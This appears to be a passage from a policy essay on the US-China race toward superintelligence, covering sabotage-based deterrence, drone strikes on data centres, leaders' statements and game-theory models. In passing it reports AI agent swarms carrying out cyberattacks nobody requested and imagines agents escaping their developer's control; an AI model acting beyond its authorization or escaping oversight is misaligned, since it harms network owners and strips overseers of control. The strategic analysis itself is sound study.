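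Rapid growth makes the damage less important. Suppose a country has 100 units of computing power and doubles its stock every year. An attack destroys 90 percent of it, but new chips continue to arrive on schedule:

| Years after the attack | Without the attack | With the attack | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 90% |
| 1 | 200 | 110 | 45% |
| 2 | 400 | 310 | 23% |
| 3 | 800 | 710 | 11% |

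A year after the attack, the country has more computing power than it had before, and it reaches 400 units less than three months late. If the attack also halved the supply of new chips in every later year, the country would reach 400 units a little over a year late. The delay therefore depends more on future chip production than on what the attack destroys.

In a more detailed model, physical attacks on American and Chinese computing cause a delay of roughly one to five years. An attack in the last year before superintelligence caused a delay of no more than three years in any scenario, even if the attacker kept destroying most new computing power as it came online. An earlier attack could gain more time, but the attacker would have less evidence that superintelligence was coming.

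The estimate rests on several debatable assumptions. One is that the victim keeps racing and spends whatever it takes to follow its original building plan. But investors and insurers might abandon data centres after the first strike, which would lengthen the delay unless the government paid instead. Another is that software keeps improving, so a given amount of computing power achieves more each year. If software progress slowed, lost chips would matter more. The model covers only attacks on computing hardware and its supply.

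The victim could also recover faster by concentrating its surviving chips in one company. If its government gave nine-tenths of them to the leading company, that alone would nearly cancel the effect of a large attack. After a weaker attack, the leading company could end up with more chips than it had before, which might even speed up its progress.

Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM to hold back the most dangerous projects for some years, until governments can verify one another's promises. They don't need it to stop those projects permanently. A rival that insisted on racing would still have to spend heavily on protecting itself, leaving less for research.

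### Iran's attacks on Amazon

The first confirmed military attack on a major cloud company came on 1 March 2026, according to the Uptime Institute (cited in Tom's Hardware, *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*). The United States and Israel had begun bombing Iran the day before. Amazon said that Iranian drones "directly struck" two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and that another landed near a third, in Bahrain, and damaged it (Fortune, *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services*, 2026). Two of Amazon's three data-centre zones in the Emirates went offline. Banks and payment services had outages (Kahn, *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, 2026).

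A second Bahraini zone failed in April, which made Amazon's whole Bahrain region unavailable. In September, more than six months after the first attacks, Amazon announced that it could not restore access to the Bahrain region or to one of the three Emirati zones, and was still working on the other two. It promised its next update on Bahrain in early 2027, according to *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*, a Reuters report in The Times of Israel.

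A few drones therefore put large commercial data centres out of action for at least half a year. This shows how fragile the buildings are, but it is weak evidence about whether strikes could stop an AGI project. Amazon's customers in the Gulf were not racing to build AGI, and most of those in Bahrain had moved their work to other regions before April. An AI developer with data centres in several places could do the same. Amazon, as a business, also had good reasons not to hurry back to a war zone, whereas a government that believed its survival was at stake would rebuild much faster.

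Iran also had little to lose by escalating, because it was already under attack. Its Revolutionary Guards said they had targeted the Bahraini site because Amazon supports the American military, according to BolNews' *AWS says It can't restore cloud services in Bahrain, UAE*. China would have to weigh an attack on data centres inside the United States very differently, not least because it would be starting a war.

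The attacks may also weaken MAIM by making a rival's intentions harder to judge. The United Arab Emirates is considering whether to spread a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus across the country, with some of it underground and defended by interceptors. Hendrycks and Khoja would treat a rival's decision to fortify its AI while refusing to negotiate as confirmation of hostile intentions. But after the attacks in the Gulf, any government has reason to fortify its data centres for protection, and its rivals may be unable to tell whether it also has hostile intentions.

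### When would a delay be worth an attack?

An attack that only postpones the danger is harder to justify. In the earlier example, China's leaders counted a nuclear war as a loss of 100 and American domination as a loss of 60. An attack with a 20 percent chance of starting a nuclear war and, if no war followed, an even chance of ending the American programme for good cut their expected loss from 60 to 44.

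Suppose instead that a successful attack delays the rival by two years, and that the leaders care 10 percent less about a loss for each year it is postponed. Domination two years from now then counts as a loss of 48.6. The expected loss from attacking rises to about 63, so the leaders do better to wait.

An attack could still make sense if the country behind might use the extra time to catch up or negotiate, and so avoid domination altogether. With the same numbers, this is how likely that has to be:

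| Delay if the attack works | Chance of escaping domination that justifies an attack |
|---|---|
| 1 year | Above 26% |
| 2 years | Above 18% |
| 3 years | Above 9% |
| 5 years | Any chance, even zero |

China is only months behind the United States, so its leaders might well think that a two-year delay would give them better than an 18 percent chance. Russia has little hope of building advanced AI itself, so an attack would mostly just delay the United States. Short delays are therefore most valuable to a close competitor, if the attack doesn't damage its own programme as badly. That condition is a serious problem for China, which also depends on foreign chips and could expect the United States to strike back at its data centres.

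The result depends heavily on the risk of war. With a 30 percent chance of nuclear war instead of 20, a two-year delay is worth an attack only if the chance of escaping domination is above 47 percent. Repeating the attack every time the victim recovers would be even more dangerous. Three attacks that each carry a 20 percent risk of nuclear war together carry a 49 percent risk.

An attack could also provoke the domination it was meant to prevent. Suppose China's leaders originally thought there was only a 50 percent chance that the United States would dominate them, which gave waiting an expected loss of 30. If an attack made the Americans certain to dominate China once they could, the expected loss from attacking would be at least 44, even if every successful delay let China escape.

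### A rival that moves too fast

MAIM works only if rivals have enough time to notice a bid for superintelligence and stop it. David Abecassis, another critic, has argued that superintelligence could follow within days or weeks once AI fully automates AI research. Mazarr adds that a country that reached superintelligence before being attacked could then block an attack. If so, the threat of sabotage gives a country that expects it a reason to hurry.

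Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put this last stage at months to years. If it is shorter, they would use inspections to enforce an earlier threshold. Delaney thinks MAIM depends on AI progressing at an intermediate speed. If progress is very fast, China may not react in time, and if it is slow, the United States may never get far enough ahead to be worth attacking.

Months might still not be enough for the cautious escalation that is supposed to make MAIM safe. If a rival needed six months to reach superintelligence, its opponent might spend two months noticing and another two agreeing on what to do. That would leave two months to try covert sabotage, check whether it had worked, issue a warning, try harsher measures and negotiate. A government that expected to run out of time would be tempted to skip the milder steps.

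### Would the threat deter, and would the attack escalate?

Rehman and colleagues doubt that a determined country would give in to a threat of sabotage, because it would lose about as much by stopping its programme voluntarily as by having it stopped by an attack. Suppose reaching superintelligence is worth 100 to a country, and a successful attack would also destroy equipment worth 20. The country is better off racing unless the attack has more than a five in six chance of stopping it. Sabotage that only causes delays is unlikely to reach that threshold.

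MIRI concludes that the attacker would have to threaten something more painful than losing the AI programme, such as strikes on other parts of the economy. Such threats are more likely to lead to a general war than threats to make a project fail.

A state facing sabotage can make threats too. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the first Trump administration said the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might decide to risk American domination rather than nuclear war. Fear of retaliation would then deter China from sabotage, and the United States could continue racing toward AGI.

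Hendrycks and Khoja think these objections blame MAIM for dangers that come from the race itself. They argue that without an agreed set of steps, frightened governments would escalate anyway, and with less warning. A country like Russia might go straight to war if it lost hope of stealing or disrupting its rivals' best models. They also argue that a bid for total dominance could count as an act of war, which would make sabotage a form of self-defence. They expect governments to accept this view as they learn what superintelligence could do, just as they came to accept nuclear deterrence, which would have sounded absurd in 1930.

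Governments have not yet accepted the idea of attacks on AI data centres. Global Times treated American talk of bombing them as close to terrorism, and American officials would be unlikely to react more calmly to a Chinese missile strike on a data centre in Virginia. Clear warnings would probably make an attack less likely to escalate than a surprise one. But a government that has publicly promised to act may also find it harder to stay out of a crisis, and the case for warnings does not show which effect would be larger.

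### Drawing the line earlier

MIRI's essay lists seven conditions for successful deterrence. The target must be unable to take the forbidden action without crossing the red line. The other side must be able to monitor the line and communicate it clearly. Its ability and willingness to carry out the threat must both be believable. The threatened harm must outweigh what the target would gain, and the target must care about both. MIRI thinks MAIM has trouble with nearly all of these conditions, especially the red line.

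It proposes moving the line much earlier, to the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of large numbers of them in data centres. Both are easier to see than a change in how a company does its research, and an attacker would have years to respond instead of weeks. But countries would have to give up advanced AI development altogether for the time being, along with its benefits.

Such a line would make violations much easier to observe, but the threat would be harder to believe. The United States and China both crossed it years ago, so a government could not use it to deter a rival without first persuading both countries to dismantle much of what they have built. Few leaders would risk a war over a data centre that might be running a bank's software. The proposal looks more workable as part of a treaty, with force as a last resort against violators, than as one rival's threat to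 another.

### Delaney's estimate

Delaney breaks the prediction behind MAIM into three steps and estimates the probability of each. The first estimate is a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, Delaney gives a 60 percent chance that it would delay American AI by at least six months through attacks ranging from cyberattacks to missile strikes. If that happened too, Delaney gives a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war. Multiplying the three gives about a 25 percent chance that the whole prediction holds.

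The same numbers imply a 42 percent chance of attacks that cause a substantial delay, and a 17 percent chance that China attacks and the United States refuses to back down. Delaney doesn't spell out the second figure, but it is more alarming because it includes the scenarios most likely to end in a major war. It may overstate the danger, though, because the three steps affect one another, as Delaney acknowledges. China would be less likely to attack if it expected the United States to fight, and the United States might not race in the first place if it thought an attack was likely.

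These are one researcher's guesses, and small changes to them matter. The chance that MAIM works as predicted would fall to 15 percent if each probability were 10 points lower and rise to 39 percent if each were 10 points higher. The 42 percent figure is compatible with Burdette and Demelash's view that preventive war is unlikely, because most of it could come from cyberattacks and covert sabotage, which Delaney considers much more likely than missile strikes.

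## What do American and Chinese leaders believe about the race?

No government can reliably measure a rival's AI programme, so leaders considering an attack on one have to rely on estimates and suspicion. Mueller argues in the volume by Kreps and colleagues that the risk of attack depends less on how close AGI is, or what it could do, than on what leaders believe about both. Fearon argues that nuclear deterrence would survive AGI, but if China's leaders believe it would not, they have the same motive to attack whether or not he is right.

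Mueller lists four things that enthusiasts expect from AGI: weapons nobody can defend against, a shield against nuclear attack, explosive economic growth, and tools that could manipulate another country's politics. Those tools would worry the Chinese Communist Party even if China's nuclear weapons were safe, because the party relies heavily on controlling information.

Mueller advises a leading country with a nervous rival not to oversell AGI's military potential. The United States will find this difficult, because AI companies get more attention on the subject than the government does, and they attract investment by making large claims. Mueller also expects foreign governments to trust actions over words and to notice whatever fits their existing suspicions.

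### What American leaders say

In 2024, a commission recommended a Manhattan-style AGI programme to Congress and wrote of "racing to and acquiring" the technology (quoted in Rendall et al.). Its advice was not binding, and private companies still lead American AI.

The Trump administration called its July 2025 AI Action Plan *Winning the Race*. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief describes the resulting policy as a wartime footing that combines maximum acceleration with efforts to deny China chips and technology. The plan recommends more than 90 actions, but most concern ordinary matters such as data centre permits, worker training and exports to allies. It also supports publishing model weights, which a government would be unlikely to do if it saw AI as a secret weapon.

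President Trump told reporters in Ireland on 13 September 2026 that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). He said people who warned about the technology were "bringing up things that won't happen". The next day he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, in a post that Townhall's *President Trump Isn't Buying the AI Doomsday Talk* (2026) reproduces. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, wanted some safety measures but didn't want the country to lose its edge.

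Trump hasn't explained what winning the AI race means. He might expect the winner to have the most profitable companies, or to be able to disarm everyone else, and "whoever wins AI wins" fits both. Chinese officials have to guess which he means, and a cautious one might assume he means the ability to disarm other countries.

American chip policy is also hard to interpret. Rendall and colleagues point out that the government has repeatedly loosened its export controls, for example by letting Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. They take this as a sign that the United States has not consistently behaved as if it were in a race. But on 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers.

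### Amodei's proposal and its critics

The most prominent American call to slow down came from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He gives two reasons. The first is that AI has been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems now help build their successors. The second is that a swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, in what he calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. Amodei fears that a similar swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

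Amodei proposes three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which Anthropic has promised to do whether or not others follow. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. He thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

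An Anthropic co-founder who proposed three steps to pace AI development doesn't want China to overtake the United States in the meantime. He supports tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment and stronger protection against model theft and distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. In May, Anthropic argued in a paper on AI leadership in 2028 that democracies must lead in AI and already have a substantial advantage in computing power.

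Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX endorsed the essay. Critics objected for different reasons. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sides with Trump and thinks a slowdown would help Beijing. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial racing is dangerous but doubts that the industry should police itself, and notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to go public.

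Other critics question the assumption that a Chinese lead would be a disaster. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei does too little to demonstrate the danger. Bauschard asks how a slightly better model would turn into military domination, and how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming lead Amodei wants. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* compares Anthropic's May paper to religious dogma.

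Chen reported for Reuters, in *China state newspaper blasts Anthropics calls to slow AI*, that the state-run Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" whose real aim was to hold back Chinese AI. If every country slowed down while the United States also tightened its chip controls, China would stay behind for longer. A Chinese official could therefore reasonably read the proposal as a plan to make the American lead permanent, even though Amodei means it to make AI safer.

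### What Chinese leaders say

China's published plans are mostly about using AI. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, set the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its AI Plus plan of August 2025 is meant to spread AI through science, industry, public services and government. It sets a target of more than 70 percent use of AI agents and AI-equipped devices by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030, but no date for AGI.

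China's companies and factories fit this emphasis on deployment. The Cipher Brief reports that ByteDance's Doubao chatbot has more than 100 million daily users and that China installs 54 percent of the world's new industrial robots. JPMorganChase describes the United States as betting on the most advanced models while China increasingly bets on deployment. Jeffrey Ding, the political scientist who writes ChinAI, has argued in his academic work that countries gain power mainly by spreading a major technology through their economies, not by inventing it first. If China's leaders think the same way, they will be less afraid of an American company reaching AGI first.

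Some leading Chinese scientists also doubt that the American method of building larger language models will lead to AGI. Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, is one of the best known. But in 2023 he urged the government to give AGI the same priority that it once gave to nuclear weapons and satellites.

Official Chinese statements can be ambiguous. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leadership body, called for attention to *tongyong* AI, which can mean either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI". Chinese companies are often clearer. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive said that AGI was only a starting point and the ultimate goal was superintelligence.

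Rendall and colleagues conclude that China is not obviously trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, at least in public. They see none of the secrecy and tight control of technology that marked the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of these actors probably believe the story, but others may be exaggerating the threat, and much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry. Rendall and colleagues warn that China might start racing if the story becomes widely accepted.

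China's response to American chips is some of the best evidence of its leaders' beliefs, because it required a sacrifice. In 2025 Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about possible security risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, and urged companies not to buy it. A government that expected its rival to have AGI within a year or two would probably have taken every chip it could get, but one planning for a longer contest might refuse them to help its own chipmakers. Beijing still objects when Washington restricts supply. Its foreign and commerce ministries both opposed the November rules on remote access, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

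### Does Beijing see American AGI as a threat to its survival?

No Chinese leader is known to have said so publicly in 2026. The nearest signs are narrower: the minister of state security has named American models as cybersecurity threats, and Global Times has written of a "silent AI Cold War". President Xi Jinping talks about keeping AI under human control, which concerns the technology itself more than American power.

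The public record is a poor guide to what Xi and his colleagues think in private. The Politburo doesn't publish its debates, and outsiders don't know what Chinese intelligence agencies tell it about American AI. A government that feared for its survival would have good reason to hide it, since admitting it would reveal weakness and might alert the Americans to a planned attack. Mao Zedong called the atomic bomb a "paper tiger" in 1946, but in January 1955 he and other Chinese leaders decided to build one.

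Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30 percent chance that China's leaders privately see an American lead in AGI as a threat to their survival. The chance that their public statements would be as calm as they are now is 70 percent if they do see it that way and 95 percent if they don't. The calm statements should then lower the analyst's estimate from 30 percent to about 24 percent.

Experts disagree about how much control Beijing has over Chinese AI. Mueller describes it as more centrally controlled than American AI, while The Cipher Brief describes fiercely competitive companies with very different business models. Mueller suggests that China's leaders, in turn, might doubt that Washington could control AGI built by a private company. Trump's public attacks on Amodei could strengthen that doubt, although in one post attacking him, Trump also claimed to have tremendous criminal and regulatory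 power over AI companies.

### The Trump and Xi meetings of 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Most of the detailed agreements were about trade, but the September meeting produced two on AI. The White House announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry confirmed both as part of an eight-point consensus.

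The White House refers to a Super Intelligence Dialogue and a channel for "SI incidents", but the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for all AI, so these names don't mean that either government expects superintelligence soon. Trump prefers the term because he thinks the word "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. He said Xi seemed to like "super intelligence" too, but China's foreign ministry said only that China respected the American wording.

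The two presidents differed more on what to do about AI. Before the September meeting, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. Xi said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) reports that on 10 November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and to reduce the risk that either misunderstands the other's systems. He added that neither country should have illusions about their differences.

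After the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported more generally that Xi wanted the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) gives both accounts. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) doesn't explain what the "minimum guardrails" are. If Bessent's account is right, this agreement goes further than the one Xi and President Biden reached in November 2024, which said only that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons.

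None of these agreements limits how fast either country develops AI, so they don't address a rival's fear of falling permanently behind. They could help after an accident, though. If American AI agents escaped their developer's control and attacked Chinese networks, the United States could quickly explain that it hadn't ordered the attack. That would help only if China answered the call and believed the explanation. In February 2023, China's defence minister refused to take a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

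The meetings also show that neither president treats the other as an enemy about to attack. But Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*), and Trump's term ends in January 2029. AGI could arrive after that, under a president whom Xi trusts less.

### Would a faster race be safer?

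Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage, in separate chapters of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, disagree about whether leaders' beliefs will become more accurate or more fearful as AGI gets closer.

Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is the ambiguous period before AGI, when each country knows something important is coming but can't tell how far along its rival is. The longer this period lasts, the more chances governments have to misjudge each other. Kreps compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Once it arrives, AGI could make crises easier to manage by predicting how a rival would react to a blockade or sanctions, especially if both governments used similar simulations.

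Kreps recommends moving fast only if rivals can see roughly what is happening, for example from published test results and the size of data centres. She concedes that a country that reveals its progress could lose out to one that doesn't, and that China might prefer secrecy. She also worries that AI errors could build up over a long chain of decisions and cause an escalation nobody wanted.

Brundage thinks the speed itself is dangerous. Companies under pressure take less care over safety, and he notes that leading developers once waited months to release some models but by 2025 often gave outside testers only days or weeks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies that let them relax their safeguards if competitors did so first. Brundage fears that countries will do the same with military AI.

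One result could be what Brundage calls a flash war, named after the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010. Automated systems on both sides would react to each other so quickly that the fighting would escalate before any human understood it. Brundage also fears that a government might attack because it thought its rival was close to neutralising the government's own nuclear weapons. The Cold War superpowers had years to develop ideas about deterrence and ways to communicate, but AI could change the military situation within weeks or months.

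Kreps and Brundage are partly worried about different causes of war. Kreps emphasises what Fearon calls private information, which openness can reduce. Brundage describes an attack on a rival close to a breakthrough, which a shift in power causes. A government that sees the shift clearly still has a reason to attack. Uncertainty might even help prevent the attack, if it leaves the government hoping that the danger isn't real.

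Whether speed reduces the total danger depends on how much it raises the danger in each year. Suppose a slow approach to AGI takes 20 years, with a 1 percent chance of war each year, and a fast one takes five:

| Approach to AGI | Chance of war each year | Chance of war before AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Slow, 20 years | 1% | 18% |
| Fast, 5 years | 1% | 5% |
| Fast, 5 years | 4% | 18% |
| Fast, 5 years | 6% | 27% |

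Going four times as fast is safer only if the danger in each year rises less than fourfold. The earlier bargaining model gives some reason to doubt that it would, since in that model a sudden loss of power could cause a war when the same loss spread over several years did not.

Kreps and Brundage also disagree about timing. Writing in 2025, Kreps expected full AGI in 15 to 30 years, while Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. AI progress in 2026 fits Brundage's forecast much better. If his timing is right, the long period of ambiguity that Kreps fears won't happen and governments have little to gain by speeding up further, though her case for openness would remain.

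Several kinds of evidence could help settle the dispute. Kreps's view would be stronger if governments' estimates of each other's AI became more similar as progress sped up, or if confrontations eased once both sides had seen what the new systems could do. Brundage's would be stronger if accidents became more serious, safety testing kept getting shorter, or companies published less as competition increased. The volume's editors think much depends on whether competition makes countries less open.

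So far the evidence on safety mostly supports Brundage. AI agents carried out cyberattacks that no one had asked for in a year of very fast progress, and the head of a leading AI company concluded that the industry had to slow down. The evidence on relations between governments is less clear, because Trump and Xi met three times in the same year and set up a channel for AI incidents.

Companies have become more open in some ways and less in others. Anthropic has promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, but those evaluators will not report to the Chinese government. OpenAI's limits on access to Astra and the secrecy about the December cryptography findings were probably sensible, since openness could have helped attackers. But they suggest that companies will hide the most dangerous abilities, the ones a worried rival most needs to understand.

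## What do game-theory models and simulated crises show?

No great power has yet had to react to a rival that was about to build AGI, so researchers study what might happen using mathematical models and exercises in which people play the governments. Most of the models are about whether countries would race recklessly, and few include the possibility of an attack.

### When is it rational to race?

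Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model two identical countries that each choose between a cautious pace of development and a faster one that neglects safety. Neither knows what the other will choose, and one of them is certain to build AGI first. The result depends on four numbers:

- A is what AGI is worth to the country that builds it first.
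- B is what it is worth to the other country, which can adopt the technology later.
- x is a cautious country's chance of being first if its rival accelerates. It is less than one half.
- c is the damage to each country if either accelerates, whether from misuse, loss of control or conflict between great powers.

If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. A country that accelerates while its rival is cautious raises its chance from 0.5 to 1 − x. This is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B) to it, but it also brings the damage c. Both countries will therefore race, whatever each expects the other to do, if

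(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.25. The better chance of being first is then worth 0.25 × 80 = 20. These are one country's expected payoffs when c is below that number and when it is above it:

| Its own choice | Its rival's choice | Payoff if c = 10 | Payoff if c = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Cautious | 60 | 60 |
| Accelerate | Cautious | 70 | 50 |
| Cautious | Accelerate | 30 | 10 |
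| Accelerate | Accelerate | 50 | 30 |

When c is 10, each country does better to race whatever its rival does, so both race and get 50, although they would have got 60 if both had been cautious. This is the prisoner's dilemma. When c is 30, a country does better to be cautious if its rival is cautious, but should still race if its rival races. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game. With these numbers, a country should be cautious only if it thinks there is more than a two in three chance that its rival will be too. If c were 200, a one in ten chance would be enough.

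In the model, even a terrible danger doesn't guarantee caution, because one reckless country does as much damage as two. A country that expects its rival to race can't prevent the damage by holding back, so it might as well try to win. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that changing this assumption would change the game. If a second racer doubled the damage from 30 to 60, for example, each country would do better to be cautious whatever its rival did.

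The model also assumes that the two governments agree about the danger. If one thinks c is 30 and the other thinks it is 10, the less worried government will race, and the more worried one, knowing this, should race too.

Copying makes racing less attractive. If the country that comes second can quickly steal or imitate the technology, B might be 80 instead of 20. A better chance of coming first is then worth only 5, and even a c of 10 is enough to make mutual caution stable.

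Neither country can attack in this model, but c includes harm from conflict between great powers, so fear of an attack could discourage racing. If racing adds a 20 percent chance of a war that would lower each country's payoff by 100, c rises from 10 to 30 and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a coordination game. This fear can discourage racing only if both governments recognise the risk and both would suffer from the war.

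### Would a longer race make agreement easier?

Abraham and colleagues also consider a race that lasts for many rounds, any of which might produce AGI. If one country breaks an agreement, its rival can punish it by racing in every later round. Suppose each round is a year, c is 10, and ordinary AI products earn the same at either pace. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving each year, a country's expected payoff is 52 if it breaks the agreement and 60 if it keeps it. If the yearly chance is 70 percent, the expected payoff from breaking the agreement rises to 64.

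The two countries can therefore stay cautious while AGI seems far away, but the agreement fails once the chance of AGI arriving in the next year passes 50 percent, because AGI will then probably arrive before the rival can punish the cheater. Punishment also requires each country to notice when the other has sped up, which is why Abraham and colleagues emphasise verification.

### What if one country is ahead?

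*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two countries, one of them ahead, that each choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing. In the model, racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. Both countries pause if they consider a catastrophe bad enough, and both race if they fear losing the race more than they fear that risk. In between, either each country will pause if it trusts the other to, or the leader pauses while the country behind races to overtake it.

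Roussel and colleagues find that both countries are most likely to race when they are nearly level. A pause is easier to sustain when the winner's prize is smaller, or when there is moderate uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. These results depend partly on the assumption that a catastrophe can be worse than losing the race. A government that considered defeat as bad as extinction would have much less reason to pause.

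If only the leader pauses, it might see its rival catching up and attack to preserve its lead, a risk the model doesn't include. Burdette and Demelash think such an attack is more likely than one by the country behind.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes, more bleakly, that the severity of a disaster makes no difference to when a country deploys AGI. As a simplified example, suppose that whoever deploys AGI first has a 50 percent chance of causing a disaster in which each country loses D. Otherwise, the deployer gains 100 and the other country gets nothing. Deploying first is worth 50 − 0.5D on average and letting the rival do it is worth −0.5D, so deploying first is better by 50 however large D is.

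Waiting doesn't make disaster less likely, because the rival will deploy anyway, so the risk of disaster doesn't affect the decision. The loser also can't retaliate. According to the Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy why deterrence can't stop AGI arms race*, Washington and Beijing are already in this "suicide region". But if Fearon is right that nuclear deterrents would survive AGI, the loser could still retaliate, and coming second would be much less frightening. Waiting could also reduce the risk of disaster if it led the rival to wait too.

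In both papers, "preemption" means rushing to build or deploy an AI system, so their results are not forecasts that one country will bomb another.

### Sabotage and strikes

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a RAND paper, includes attacks in its model. It begins with a single round in which the United States and China would both grow fastest if they cooperated. But each does better individually by sabotaging the other, so both do.

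In an invented example, each country gains 4 if both cooperate. If only one sabotages the other, the saboteur gains 5 and the victim gains 1. If both sabotage, each gains 2. Each country therefore gains 1 more by sabotaging, whatever the other does. If the risk of retaliation reduced a saboteur's gain by more than 1, both countries would cooperate. Root's starting point therefore depends on sabotage being effective and carrying little risk, which critics of MAIM doubt.

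Root then adds three things to the game: wonder weapons that might follow an AGI breakthrough, repeated rounds, and the chance to strike first. Each makes competition fiercer and the relationship less stable. The result for repeated rounds is surprising because repetition can help countries cooperate in Abraham and colleagues' model. This may be because Root has already added wonder weapons, and the threat of later punishment does little to reassure a country that expects its rival to get one.

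Cooperation becomes possible only when Root adds dangers that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misaligned AI or the spread of AI to people who would misuse it. In the invented example, suppose any sabotage also prevents the two countries from controlling these dangers and leaves each of them worse off by 2. A lone saboteur then gains only 3, less than the 4 it would get by cooperating. But if one country sabotages anyway, the other does better by sabotaging too, so cooperation requires each to trust the other. In Root's game, the countries could then cooperate on nonproliferation.

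### Is it safer to know how close a rival is?

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, study what happens when countries learn about each other's abilities. In their model, two countries race to build a dangerous technology, and effort spent on safety slows them down. The winner then uses the technology, which either works safely or causes a disaster that harms both countries.

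In a model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, a country that learns it is far ahead or far behind competes less and takes more care, but one that learns the race is close cuts safety drastically to win. Which effect is larger depends on how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead in performance improves the chance of winning. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55 percent chance of winning when decisiveness is 1 and an 88 percent chance when it is 10. They find that public information makes a disaster less likely than private information does, except when decisiveness is high.

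The American atomic bomb project shows how much a mistaken belief about a rival can matter. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. The openness that Kreps recommends may not suit AI, however. A fast intelligence explosion could turn a small lead into a decisive one, and in such a race openness might encourage both countries to neglect safety.

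Emery-Xu and colleagues focus on accidents and leave out preventive attacks. Including such attacks could reverse their advice. In their model, a country that discovers it is far behind takes fewer safety risks, but in Powell's model of shifting power, a country that expects to fall far behind may go to war. Publishing accurate information about a large lead could therefore make an accident less likely and an attack more likely.

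In a model by Bas and Coe, a strong state receives imperfect information about a rival's new weapons programme. The estimated time until the programme succeeds predicts preventive war better than the programme's existence. If AI works the same way, a credible report that a rival is six months from AGI would be much more dangerous than the knowledge that it is trying to build it.

The historical evidence on whether arms races lead to war is mixed. Early studies found that wars were more common when states armed quickly. A 1997 study by Sample found the same for most arms races, but not for nuclear build-ups or races between bitter rivals. This is mildly reassuring about the United States and China. However, these studies covered existing kinds of weapons, and AGI might change the balance of power much faster.

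### The Intelligence Rising games

Exercises with human players can include bluffing, confusion and anger, which most models leave out. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) provides the largest set of results on an AI race, describing 43 games of Intelligence Rising played between September 2020 and July 2024.

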